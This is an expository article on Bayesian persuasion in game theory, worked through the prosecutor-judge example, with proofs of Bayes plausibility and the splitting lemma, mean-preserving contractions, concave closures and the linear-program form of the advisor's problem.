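# Bayesian persuasion and Bayes plausibility: what an advisor can and cannot lead a decision-maker to believe

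## The advisor, the decision-maker and the prosecutor example

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of game theory about influence through information alone. An advisor controls what a decision-maker learns. The decision-maker then takes an action that matters to both of them, though they may want different things. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, compares persuasion with two more familiar ways of changing what people do: altering their incentives, by payment or threat, and making an action easier to carry out. The advisor can do neither. The decision-maker also reasons correctly and knows that the advisor chose the information with its own interest in mind.

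Such an advisor can gain even when the listener is rational and corrects for the slant, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the article behind the field's standard model. They open with a prosecutor who gets twice as many convictions as he would by revealing the whole truth, although he never lies and the judge makes no error of reasoning. The same theory puts exact limits on how far he can persuade the judge.

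### The model

The right decision depends on an unknown fact, called the state, such as whether a defendant is guilty or how able a student is. Before any advice, the advisor and the decision-maker assign the same probabilities, called the prior, to the possible states.

The advisor chooses only a signal, which here means the whole rule that sets the probability of each message in each state, not a single message. In a medical test, for example, the error rates make up the signal, and a positive or negative result is a message. A signal is also called an "experiment" or an "information structure". Economists tend to call the two parties sender and receiver, or principal and agent.

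After seeing a message, the decision-maker revises the prior into a posterior, the new probabilities of the states, and takes whichever action has the highest expected payoff given that posterior. Write μ₀(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, and π(m | ω) for the probability that the signal produces message m when the state is ω. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

μ(ω | m) = π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(m | ω′) μ₀(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

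The numerator is the probability that the state is ω and the message is m, and the denominator is the total probability of m. So the posterior is the share of occurrences of m that come from state ω.

The moves come in this order, following Kamenica:

1. The advisor chooses a signal.
2. The decision-maker observes which signal the advisor chose.
3. Chance draws the state, with the probabilities in the prior.
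4. Chance draws a message, with the probabilities that the signal fixes for that state.
5. The decision-maker observes the message.
6. The decision-maker acts.

Because the advisor chooses the signal before the state exists, the choice reveals nothing about the state. The decision-maker sees the signal and therefore knows the error rates behind every message. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) lists what both sides know at the outset: the possible states, actions and messages, the prior, and each other's payoffs. The signal is public and binding, and only the state is hidden.

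This leaves the decision-maker with very little strategy. It computes a posterior and picks the best action, behaviour that Kamenica calls "mechanical". The advisor makes the strategic choices in step 1.

The same mathematics can apply when the advisor already knows the facts. A school, for example, may know each student's ability, perhaps even before it chooses how to grade. Kamenica points out that this makes no difference as long as the student body is large, so that everyone knows the spread of abilities, and the rule for turning ability into grades is public. The school is then the advisor, its grading policy is the signal, and employers are the decision-maker.

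### Three assumptions

The basic theory assumes commitment, a common prior and updating by Bayes' rule. All three assumptions hold for the models below unless stated otherwise.

Commitment means that the advisor fixes its signal before learning the state and cannot depart from it afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in the working paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, split this into a promise to disclose everything the advisor learns and a promise to limit what it learns. A prosecutor who withheld an unfavourable laboratory result would break the first promise. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption in the courtroom on legal grounds. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. The prosecutor will volunteer evidence against the accused anyway. Clinical trials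 also come close to commitment, since the major medical journals will consider only trials whose organisers registered them publicly before enrolling anyone.

This is still a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede in a footnote that if an unexpected witness turns up, *Brady* obliges the prosecutor to report that as well, so the law supports their model only if he controls what evidence is produced. Older models gave the advisor much less power to commit. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, for instance, the advisor knows the state and can say anything, true or false, without penalty. The strong assumption is useful because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an advisor with commitment gains at least as much as it would in any alternative communication game, so results under commitment are upper bounds on what communication can achieve. An advisor can sometimes reach the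 upper bound without commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), it gathers information in private, chooses which verifiable findings to show, and does just as well under fairly general conditions.

A common prior means that the advisor and decision-maker start from the same probabilities. This assumption can fail when one side knows less than the other. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an experienced judge knows what share of defendants are guilty, but a novice prosecutor has to infer it from the record of past cases. If he wants a guarantee against the worst case, he plans for the lowest rate of guilt that the record allows. The two sides can also disagree about the probabilities. Kamenica reports a result of Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara that, when the action depends only on the decision-maker's expectation of the state, an advisor with a different prior can nearly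 always gain from some signal. This holds even when the decision-maker's mistake already favours the advisor.

Updating by Bayes' rule means that the decision-maker combines the prior with each message, giving the message exactly the weight its error rates warrant. The decision-maker does not discount a message because of the advisor's motives, since these add no information once the error rates are known. Of the three assumptions, this is probably the hardest for real people to meet. Kamenica and Gentzkow explained in the working paper that they made it because nobody can tell how much real persuasion depends on failures of reason without first knowing how much would work on someone who reasons perfectly.

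### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant, who is either guilty or innocent. She gets a payoff of 1 for the just verdict and 0 for the unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whatever the truth. Both put the prior probability of guilt at 0.3.

If the judge's posterior probability of guilt is μ, her expected payoff is μ from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting. So she convicts when μ is at least 0.5. This is her action threshold, the lowest posterior at which she takes the action.

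The prosecutor's signal is his investigation, meaning whom he subpoenas, which forensic tests he orders, and what he asks the expert witness. He chooses it freely but must report whatever he finds. Of 100 such defendants, 30 would be guilty and 70 innocent.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's belief that each defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, below her threshold, and she acquits all 100. If he investigates so thoroughly that the truth always comes out, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

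He can do better than either. Kamenica and Gentzkow's best signal has two messages, "guilty" and "innocent", with these probabilities:

| | message "guilty" | message "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| defendant is guilty | 1 | 0 |
| defendant is innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

This is a test that never clears a guilty person and clears an innocent one only four times in seven. When the judge sees "guilty", Bayes' rule gives her

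(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5,

which is exactly her threshold, and she convicts. When she sees "innocent" her posterior is 0, because no guilty defendant ever produces that message, and she acquits. The message "guilty" comes up with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. So she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing full well that 70 of them are innocent.

Nobody has deceived her. She knows how the test works, why the prosecutor chose it, and that half the people she convicts are innocent. But when the result is "guilty", the odds of guilt are even, so she has nothing to gain by acquitting. She hasn't gained from the evidence either, since her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everybody. She might wish she could commit in advance to ignoring such a weak test, but the model allows only the prosecutor to make a commitment.

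The prosecutor gains from persuasion because the judge convicts once her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. Full disclosure makes her certain about each guilty defendant, which is more than he needs. The better signal mixes innocent defendants in with the guilty until her belief is just high enough to convict. The other message lowers her belief from 0.3 to 0, but this doesn't hurt him because she would acquit at 0.3 anyway.

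The next table keeps the message "guilty" certain for guilty defendants and varies only how many innocent ones also draw it.

| share of innocent defendants who draw "guilty" | judge's posterior after "guilty" | convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 1 | 30 |
| 2/7 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 3/7 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1 (no information) | 0.3 | 0 |

Convictions rise as the test labels a larger share of innocent people "guilty", but drop to zero once that share passes 3/7. At 4/7, the message "guilty" covers 30 guilty people and 40 innocent ones, so the judge's posterior falls short of 0.5 and she acquits everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other signal, with any number of messages, does as well as the one at 3/7.

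The example assumes that the prosecutor can discover the truth and can order a test with an error rate of exactly 3/7. Both assumptions may be unrealistic. Kamenica and Gentzkow address the first by redefining the state as the result of the most informative investigation available, so that "full disclosure" means disclosing only that result. The second is harder to defend, because even after the redefinition the prosecutor must be able to make his best evidence less informative by whatever amount he chooses.

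### What happens at exactly 0.5

The 60% conviction rate depends on the judge convicting at the threshold, where she is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume throughout that an indifferent decision-maker takes the action the advisor prefers. In this example, the assumption barely helps the prosecutor. Suppose the judge acquitted when indifferent. He could then lower the share of innocent defendants who draw "guilty" from 3/7, about 0.429, to 0.42. Her posterior after "guilty" would be 0.3/0.594, or about 0.505, so she would strictly prefer to convict, and she would do so 59.4% of the time. With a smaller reduction, he could get as close to 60% as he liked. The assumption matters only because it lets him reach exactly 60%, so that a best signal exists.

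The convention that the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor can matter. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) give the judge two ways to convict, life in prison and the death penalty, between which she is always indifferent. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and an execution at −1, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If ties go his way, his best signal leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0 half the time and at 0.5 the other half, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If ties go against him, the same signal gives him −0.5, and he would do better to reveal nothing and get 0. Raising her belief above 0.5 doesn't help, because she remains indifferent between the two sentences however strong the evidence of guilt. The paper also shows that, with finitely many states and actions, this problem disappears if every action the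 decision-maker might choose is the single best one at some belief. Acquitting and convicting in the original example both meet this condition.

### Where the model came from

The mathematics behind the prosecutor example dates from the 1960s. Between 1966 and 1968, as Kamenica recounts, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of game theorists that included Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One concern was that American negotiators might reveal the nature of the US arsenal by the way they bargained. Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeat a game forever when only one of them knows which game it is, so the informed player's moves can reveal what he knows. Part of their solution is essentially the advisor's problem, but Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, stresses that their informed player already knows the state and cannot commit to a rule.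 Economists took some forty years to turn the technique into a theory of persuasion. In May 2009 Rayo and Segal (2009), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, modelled an advertising platform that commits to a disclosure rule before an advertisement is drawn at random. They found that the platform typically profits by lumping lucrative but less relevant advertisements together with relevant but less lucrative ones. The journal version is Rayo and Segal (2010), *Optimal Information Disclosure*. Kamenica and Gentzkow's working paper, which already includes the prosecutor example, is from November 2009, and the published article is from 2011. Ten years later Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion and information design*, described the subject as one of the most prolific in recent economic theory.

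### The question about beliefs

The prosecutor wants convictions, but he can influence only the judge's belief. His best signal puts her at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%. He would prefer to have her at 0.5 every time, but under any signal her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3 (here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). What an advisor can get a decision-maker to do therefore depends on which posteriors it can induce and how often it can induce each one. The prosecutor could make his evidence as precise or imprecise as he liked, and the judge could be sure of how he had produced it. The example leaves open which beliefs an advisor can induce without all of these advantages.

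## Why the average posterior must equal the prior

The judge's two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to her prior of 0.3, because beliefs formed by Bayes' rule always average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible". Every signal produces such a set, and every such set can be produced by some signal. An advisor can therefore choose the posteriors directly, without first considering tests and error rates, as long as they average to the prior.

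### The proof

Write P(m) for the total probability of message m, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Multiplying the posterior μ(ω | m) by P(m) cancels that denominator and leaves π(m | ω) μ₀(ω), the probability that the state is ω and the message is m. Now add up over all messages:

Σ P(m) μ(ω | m) = Σ π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) = μ₀(ω).

The last step holds because some message always arrives, so in each state the probabilities π(m | ω) sum to 1 over all messages. This is the law of total probability, by which the joint probabilities of ω and each message add up to the probability of ω.

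Counting defendants shows the same thing. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. An investigation sorts the 100 into groups, one for each message, and the judge's posterior for each group is the share of its members who are guilty. However the prosecutor sorts them, the groups together still contain 30 guilty people, so the average of the shares, weighted by group size, is 0.3.

The proof doesn't depend on payoffs or motives, so a hostile advisor and a friendly one face the same constraint. The constraint also holds if the advisor sometimes stays silent, because silence is then one of the messages and has its own posterior.

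### From posteriors back to a signal

The converse is known as the splitting lemma. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, credit it to David Blackwell's work of 1951 as well as to Aumann and Maschler and to Kamenica and Gentzkow. Suppose an advisor wants to induce the posteriors μ₁, …, μₖ with probabilities τ₁, …, τₖ, and these average to the prior. Assign one message to each posterior, and let message i occur in state ω with probability

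π(i | ω) = μᵢ(ω) τᵢ / μ₀(ω).

This is a valid signal. Its probabilities are nonnegative, and for each state they sum to 1 over the messages, because Σ τᵢ μᵢ(ω) equals μ₀(ω) by assumption. It also produces the posteriors the advisor wants. Message i has total probability Σ π(i | ω) μ₀(ω) = τᵢ Σ μᵢ(ω) = τᵢ, where the sums run over states, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior π(i | ω) μ₀(ω) / τᵢ = μᵢ(ω). The formula fails only for a state with prior probability zero. Such a state never occurs, so, as *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) points out, the advisor can choose its message probabilities arbitrarily.

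To apply the formula to the posteriors 0 and 0.5, start with the weights. When there are two states and two posteriors, a below the prior p and b above it, the averaging condition forces the weight on b to be (p − a)/(b − a). Here that is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the posterior 0. The formula then gives:

| | message for posterior 0.5 | message for posterior 0 |
|---|---|---|
| defendant is guilty | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 | 0 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0 |
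| defendant is innocent | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 | 1 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7 |

These are the error rates of the prosecutor's best test. The same steps work for any other pair of beliefs. To leave the judge with a belief of either 0.1 or 0.9, the prosecutor must produce the higher belief a quarter of the time. The formula then gives a test that flags 75% of the guilty and 1 in 28 of the innocent.

Some sets of posteriors cannot average to the prior under any weights. With two states, the prior must lie between the lowest posterior and the highest, so if the judge's prior is 0.3, no signal can have 0.4 and 0.9 as its only posteriors. A signal that sometimes raises her belief that the defendant is guilty must at other times lower it.

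### How often a belief can reach a given level

Bayes plausibility puts a ceiling on persuasion. Let q be the probability that the judge's posterior ends at or above some level t. Those cases contribute at least q × t to her average posterior, and the remaining cases contribute at least 0, since no probability is negative. The average is the prior p, so q × t can't exceed p, and therefore

q ≤ p / t.

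Statisticians know this as Markov's inequality. When t is at least p, the advisor can reach the ceiling by splitting the prior between t and 0. When t is below p, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. For the judge's prior of 0.3:

| level t | highest probability of a posterior at or above t | who is in the pile, per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30 guilty, 70 innocent |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 guilty, 45 innocent |
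| 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 guilty, 30 innocent |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 guilty, 20 innocent |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 30 guilty, 10 innocent |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 30 guilty, 3.3 innocent |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30 guilty, 0 innocent |

Every row holds all 30 guilty defendants, plus as many innocent ones as the pile can take before its share of guilty people falls below t. Full disclosure makes the judge certain of guilt in 30 cases, so shaping the evidence can multiply the number of cases at or above t by at most 1/t. At a threshold of 0.5 this doubles the convictions, but at 0.9 it adds only a ninth. The prosecutor therefore gains little from shaping the evidence when the judge demands strong proof.

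Releasing the evidence in stages doesn't raise the bound, even if the prosecutor needs the judge's belief to reach t only once. If he stops presenting evidence as soon as it does, all the evidence he has presented amounts to one signal, and the bound applies to that signal.

A matching limit applies to pushing beliefs down. The probability that the posterior ends at or below s is at most (1 − p)/(1 − s). If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, a defence lawyer can bring the judge's belief in guilt to 0.1 or lower in at most 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, of cases.

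The constraint fixes the average belief, but the average action can still change. Under the prosecutor's best test, the judge's average belief in guilt stays at 0.3, yet the conviction rate rises from 0 to 60% because she switches from acquittal to conviction when her belief reaches 0.5. If she instead set a fine in proportion to her belief, no evidence could change the average fine.

### What happens to the guilty and to the innocent

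Beliefs average to the prior across all defendants, but not among the guilty alone or among the innocent alone. Arieli and colleagues give a formula for how likely a posterior is within one state. Multiply the posterior's overall probability by the probability it assigns to that state, then divide by the state's prior probability. In the prosecutor example, the judge's belief in guilt is always 0.5 when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, her belief is 0.5 with probability 3/7 and 0 with probability 4/7, an average of 3/14, or about 0.21. Weighting the two averages by the prior gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 3/14 = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3.

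The evidence moves the judge toward the truth on average, but she still convicts three of every seven innocent defendants. Bayes plausibility limits how many innocent defendants can be convicted, though it doesn't protect any particular one. If the judge convicts only when the posterior probability of guilt is at least t, she convicts at most (1 − t)/t innocent defendants for every guilty one, and only 30 defendants are guilty. At a threshold of 0.9, the prosecutor can get at most 3.3 of the 70 innocent defendants convicted, just under 5%.

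With two states, any signal that moves beliefs raises the average belief in guilt when the defendant is guilty and lowers it when the defendant is innocent. Let V be the variance of the posterior, which measures how far the signal spreads beliefs. By the formula from Arieli and colleagues, the average belief in guilt when the defendant is guilty equals the average of the squared posterior divided by p, which is p + V/p. When the defendant is innocent, the average is p − V/(1 − p). In the example V is 0.06, which again gives 0.5 and 3/14.

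Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that for any number of states the expected posterior on the true state is never below its prior. The guarantee can be weak, as their example shows. Alice gives probability 0.1 to her die being loaded, in which case it shows a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. Suppose it is loaded and she throws it once. Four times in five she sees another number, and her belief that the die is loaded falls to 0.0964, further from the truth. A five raises it to 0.1176. On average her belief rises, but only to 0.10064. None of the many economists and statisticians they asked claimed to have known the result, although I. J. Good had published a stronger version in 1965 and attributed it to Alan Turing.

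<br>

The average also depends on whose probabilities are used to weight the posteriors. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) considers a trader who knows that an asset is good while the market does not. Before the next quarterly report, the market expects its belief to stay the same on average, but the trader expects it to rise and so buys now. An advisor who merely starts with a higher prior than the decision-maker also expects the decision-maker's belief to rise on average. A prosecutor who put the probability of guilt at 0.5 would expect his test to leave the judge, who starts at 0.3, at about 0.36 on average (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/14). He could sincerely expect honest evidence to raise her belief in guilt, even though she would expect no change on average.

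With more than two states, an advisor who knows the exact state may expect a signal to weaken belief in a true claim. Hart and Rinott take three equally likely states, here called A, B and C, and consider the claim "B or C", which has prior probability 2/3. Their signal has two messages, one that raises belief in the claim to 10/13 and one that lowers it to 6/11. The favourable message comes up 3/4 of the time in state B but only half the time in state C. In state C, belief in the claim therefore averages about 0.657, slightly below the prior of 0.667, even though the claim is true. An advisor who knows only that the claim is true should still expect the signal to strengthen belief in it.

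### The principle's other names

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known now, equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. A Bayesian's belief is also a martingale, because Bayes plausibility holds at each new message, with the latest posterior serving as the prior. Arieli and colleagues therefore call Bayes plausibility the "martingale property", while *Bias Detection Via Signaling* (2024) uses the name "Bayesian consistency condition".

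The closest idea in philosophy is the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will". It requires your present probability for a claim to be r, on the supposition that your future probability for it will be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives Bayes plausibility, but Bayes plausibility doesn't imply reflection. A judge could toss a coin and, with no evidence, move her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 on heads and to 0.1 on tails. Her beliefs would average to 0.3, but she would violate reflection, because only 30% of the defendants she puts at 0.5 would be guilty. The judge in the persuasion model satisfies both conditions because she uses Bayes' rule. Kamenica describes her beliefs as well calibrated, meaning that half of all the defendants to whom she assigns a 0.5 probability of guilt should turn out to be guilty.

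Reflection has well-known exceptions when applied to real people. Someone who expects to be drunk this evening and feel sure they can drive home safely shouldn't feel sure of it now. In these exceptions, beliefs change for some reason other than evidence, and the assumption of Bayesian updating rules out such changes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named the principle "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay. He stresses that a strong chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a weak chance of strong evidence in the other. If a judge's belief is 0.3 and she expects it to rise to 0.32 with probability 0.9, it must fall to 0.12 on average in the remaining cases. Yudkowsky's example of a violation is the witch trials, where accusers took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, since witches would pretend to be good. If both possible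 findings would raise the judge's belief, it should already have been higher.

### When only the expected state matters

In many decisions, the decision-maker cares only about the expected value of a number, such as the quality of a product. A buyer, for example, might pay a price equal to the quality she expects. The advisor then cares only about the posterior mean, which is the expected value after a message. Posterior means must average to the prior mean, by the same proof as before, but the advisor cannot produce every distribution of posterior means that meets this condition.

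Kamenica and Gentzkow show the problem with three equally likely states, −1, 0 and 1, so the prior mean is 0. Posterior means of −1 and 1, each half the time, would average to 0, but no signal can produce them. A posterior mean of 1 requires certainty that the state is 1, which happens only a third of the time, and neither posterior mean can arise when the state is 0.

An advisor can induce a distribution of posterior means exactly when it is a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. Whitmeyer (2019), in *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions*, describes such a contraction as collapsing portions of a distribution to their averages. In the example, an advisor who lumps states 0 and 1 together induces a mean of 1/2 with probability 2/3 and a mean of −1 with probability 1/3. If he instead groups half the cases of state 0 with state 1 and the other half with state −1, he induces means of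 2/3 and −2/3, each with probability 1/2.

Let G(x) be the prior probability that the state is at most x, and F(x) the probability that the posterior mean is at most x. F is a mean-preserving contraction of G exactly when the area under F, from the lowest state up to x, never exceeds the area under G, and the two areas are equal at the highest state. Suppose the posterior mean is −c or c, each with probability 1/2. Up to x = 0, the area under F is c/2 and the area under G is 1/3, so c can be at most 2/3. The advisor who divided state 0 evenly therefore spread the two means as far apart as any signal could.

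Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, proves that a signal can induce a distribution of posterior means if and only if the distribution passes this test. A distribution passes exactly when the average of every convex function (one whose graph curves upward or is straight) is no higher under it than under the prior. Every signal's distribution passes because replacing a group of states by their mean never raises the average of a convex function. Proving the converse requires constructing a signal for each distribution that passes. This construction needs a source of randomness independent of the state, much as the prosecutor needs some way to pick out 3/7 of the innocent.

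Economists, including Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) in *The Persuasion Duality*, often credit the result to a 1965 theorem of Volker Strassen. Sinander objects that Strassen's theorem addresses a different problem, in which one may choose both the message and the state variable, provided the state variable has the right distribution. In a persuasion problem, the state is given and the advisor chooses only the signal. Both problems allow the same set of distributions, so the dispute is over the proof and the credit. Sinander traces versions of the result he needs to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929 and to Blackwell in 1951. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, used the characterisation to solve a class of persuasion problems.

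With only two states, 0 and 1, the posterior mean is the posterior probability of state 1, and an advisor can induce any distribution of it whose average equals the prior. With more states, the highest achievable probability of persuasion can be lower than p/t. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior mean is 0.5, and a buyer purchases only if she expects quality of at least 0.75. Here p/t is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, but the best two-thirds of products have an average quality of only 2/3, which is too low for her to buy. The seller can recommend at most the best half, whose average is exactly 0.75, and so makes the sale half the time.

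## The advisor's best signal, and when it gains nothing

An advisor can induce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. To pick the best set, it needs to know what each posterior is worth. The value function v gives the advisor's expected payoff at each posterior, once the decision-maker has taken the best action there. Write w(a, ω) for the advisor's payoff from action a in state ω, and a\*(μ) for the decision-maker's best action at posterior μ, with ties going the advisor's way. Then

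v(μ) = Σ μ(ω) w(a\*(μ), ω), where the sum runs over states.

Kamenica points out that the advisor's expected payoff depends on the posterior in two ways. The posterior determines the decision-maker's action, and it gives the probabilities for averaging the advisor's payoff from that action across the states. The prosecutor cares only about the verdict, so his value function is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

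### The concave closure

We can plot v against the probability of guilt. A signal with two possible posteriors gives two points on this graph. Bayes plausibility fixes the probability of each posterior, so the signal's expected payoff is the height of the straight line between the points at the prior. For example, if the prosecutor's signal leaves the judge at either 0.1 or 0.9, the line runs from height 0 to height 1. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.25, so the prosecutor gets a conviction a quarter of the time.

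The same reasoning works for any number of states and messages:

1. A signal that induces posteriors μ₁, …, μₖ with probabilities τ₁, …, τₖ has expected payoff Σ τᵢ v(μᵢ).
2. Take the weighted average of the points (μᵢ, v(μᵢ)), using the weights τᵢ. It lies directly above the prior, at a height equal to the expected payoff.
3. Conversely, by the splitting lemma, every weighted average of points on the graph that lies above the prior comes from some signal.
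4. The advisor's best payoff is therefore the greatest height that any such average reaches above the prior.

As the prior μ₀ varies, this greatest height, V(μ₀), traces out the concave closure of v, which is the lowest concave function that is never below v. V is never below v because the advisor can always stay silent. V is concave because, if the prior is a weighted average of two beliefs, the advisor can first split it between them and then use the best signal from each, so V at the prior is at least the same weighted average of V at the two beliefs. V is the lowest such function because, if H is concave and never below v, any signal's payoff Σ τᵢ v(μᵢ) is at most Σ τᵢ H(μᵢ), which by concavity is at most H(μ₀).

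The advisor's persuasive power is V(μ₀) − v(μ₀), the gap between the two graphs at the prior. For the prosecutor, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at certain innocence to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat, so V(p) = min(1, 2p). At a prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, and since he would get 0 without a signal, his persuasive power is also 0.6. The sloping line touches the value function at 0 and 0.5, which are the two posteriors of his best signal. His power would be 0.02 at a prior of 0.01, 0.98 at a prior of 0.49, and 0 at a prior of 0.5, where the judge convicts without any evidence.

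With more actions, the closure can have several straight pieces. Suppose the judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 0.4, imposes a light sentence from 0.4 up to 0.8, and imposes a heavy one from 0.8. The prosecutor values an acquittal at 0, a light sentence at 0.6 and a heavy one at 1. With a prior of 0.3, he does best with posteriors of 0 and 0.4, for a payoff of 0.45. With a prior of 0.5, he does best with posteriors of 0.4 and 0.8, which always lead to a sentence and give a payoff of 0.7. If he valued the light sentence at only 0.4, he would no longer aim for it, because the line between his payoffs at posteriors of 0 and 0.8 has a height of 0.5 at 0.4.

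Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of the original example hold much more widely. The judge acquits only people she knows to be innocent, and when she convicts she is indifferent. Under the advisor's best signal, if the decision-maker takes the action that the advisor likes least in every state, the decision-maker must be certain that this action is right. Otherwise the advisor could send a different message in some of the doubtful cases and get an action it prefers. The second result applies when persuasion helps the advisor and there are finitely many actions. At any posterior that rules out no state, the decision-maker is then indifferent between two actions, because a stronger preference would take more evidence than the advisor needs to get the action it wants. The only exceptions arise from certain coincidences in the advisor's payoffs.

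### Full disclosure and silence

Information spreads beliefs out around the prior. If the value function is convex, so that its graph curves upward, the advisor gains from every spread and full disclosure is best. If the value function is concave, every spread either hurts the advisor or makes no difference, so silence is best. If the graph is a straight line, the function is both convex and concave, and all signals are equally good.

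Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example includes all three cases. A politician wants to set a policy equal to the socially best level ω, which lies between 0 and 1, and so picks its expected value. The lobbyist's ideal policy is sω + (1 − s)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed target above 1 and s, between 0 and 1, measures how far the lobbyist's wishes follow the public interest. Each loses the square of the distance between the policy and their own ideal. Expanding the lobbyist's loss gives terms whose average no signal can change, plus one that matters:

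(2s − 1) × (expected value of ω)².

This is convex when s is above 1/2, so the lobbyist funds a fully revealing study. When s is below 1/2 it is concave, and the lobbyist funds no study. The target ω\* does not affect this choice, however extreme it is, because it changes the lobbyist's average payoff by the same amount under every signal.

The lobbyist never wants a slanted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast this with the observation that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example. The last explanation is plausible because the result depends heavily on quadratic losses, and the prosecutor, whose payoffs have a different shape, does want a slanted investigation.

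The advisor's uncertainty about its audience also changes the shape of the value function. When the decision-maker has private preferences, Kamenica and Gentzkow average the advisor's payoff over them. Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's threshold and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. At a posterior of μ, the judge convicts with probability μ. The prosecutor's value function is therefore a straight line, so every investigation gets him a conviction 30% of the time, and his persuasive power falls from 0.6 to 0.

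### Recommended actions and the linear program

With two states, or perhaps three, one can draw the value function and find the best signal from the graph. For larger problems, it is often easier to work with actions than with beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the advisor loses nothing by sending only recommendations, such as "convict" or "acquit", that the decision-maker is willing to follow. Any signal can be turned into recommendations by merging all the messages that lead to the same action. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so if convicting is best at each of two beliefs, it is also best at any average of them, and the decision-maker acts as before.

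Willingness to follow a recommendation is called obedience. Write u(a, ω) for the decision-maker's payoff and π(a | ω) for the probability that the advisor recommends action a in state ω. The advisor's problem, in the form used by Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, is to choose these probabilities to maximise

Σ Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) w(a, ω), summed over states and actions,

subject to two kinds of constraint. In each state, the probabilities must be nonnegative and sum to 1. And for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

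Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0, summed over states.

This second constraint, called obedience, requires that a decision-maker told to take action a cannot do better on average by taking action b. The objective and the constraints are all linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

Let x be the probability that the prosecutor's test recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and y the probability that it does so when the defendant is innocent. He maximises 0.3x + 0.7y. The judge obeys "convict" if 0.3x ≥ 0.7y, and she obeys "acquit" if 0.7(1 − y) ≥ 0.3(1 − x). Raising x increases his payoff and loosens both constraints, so he sets x = 1. The first constraint then caps y at 3/7, so his best test recommends convicting an innocent defendant with probability 3/7.

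Dughmi and Xu give the example of a financial advisor. There are two stocks, and each is independently of low, medium or high type with equal probability. Short-term returns are 0 for a low stock, slightly more than 1 for a medium one and 2 for a high one. Long-term returns are 1 for a medium stock and 0 for the others. The investor cares about the short term and the advisor about the long term. If the advisor reveals everything, the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one, and the expected long-term return is 1/3. Revealing nothing also gives 1/3. The advisor can get 5/9 by recommending the medium stock when there is exactly one and choosing at random otherwise. The investor follows the recommendation because it hides whether the other stock is low or high. When there is exactly one medium stock, the other is equally likely to be low or high, so its expected short-term return is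 1, slightly less than the medium stock's. In all other cases, the two stocks have the same expected short-term return.

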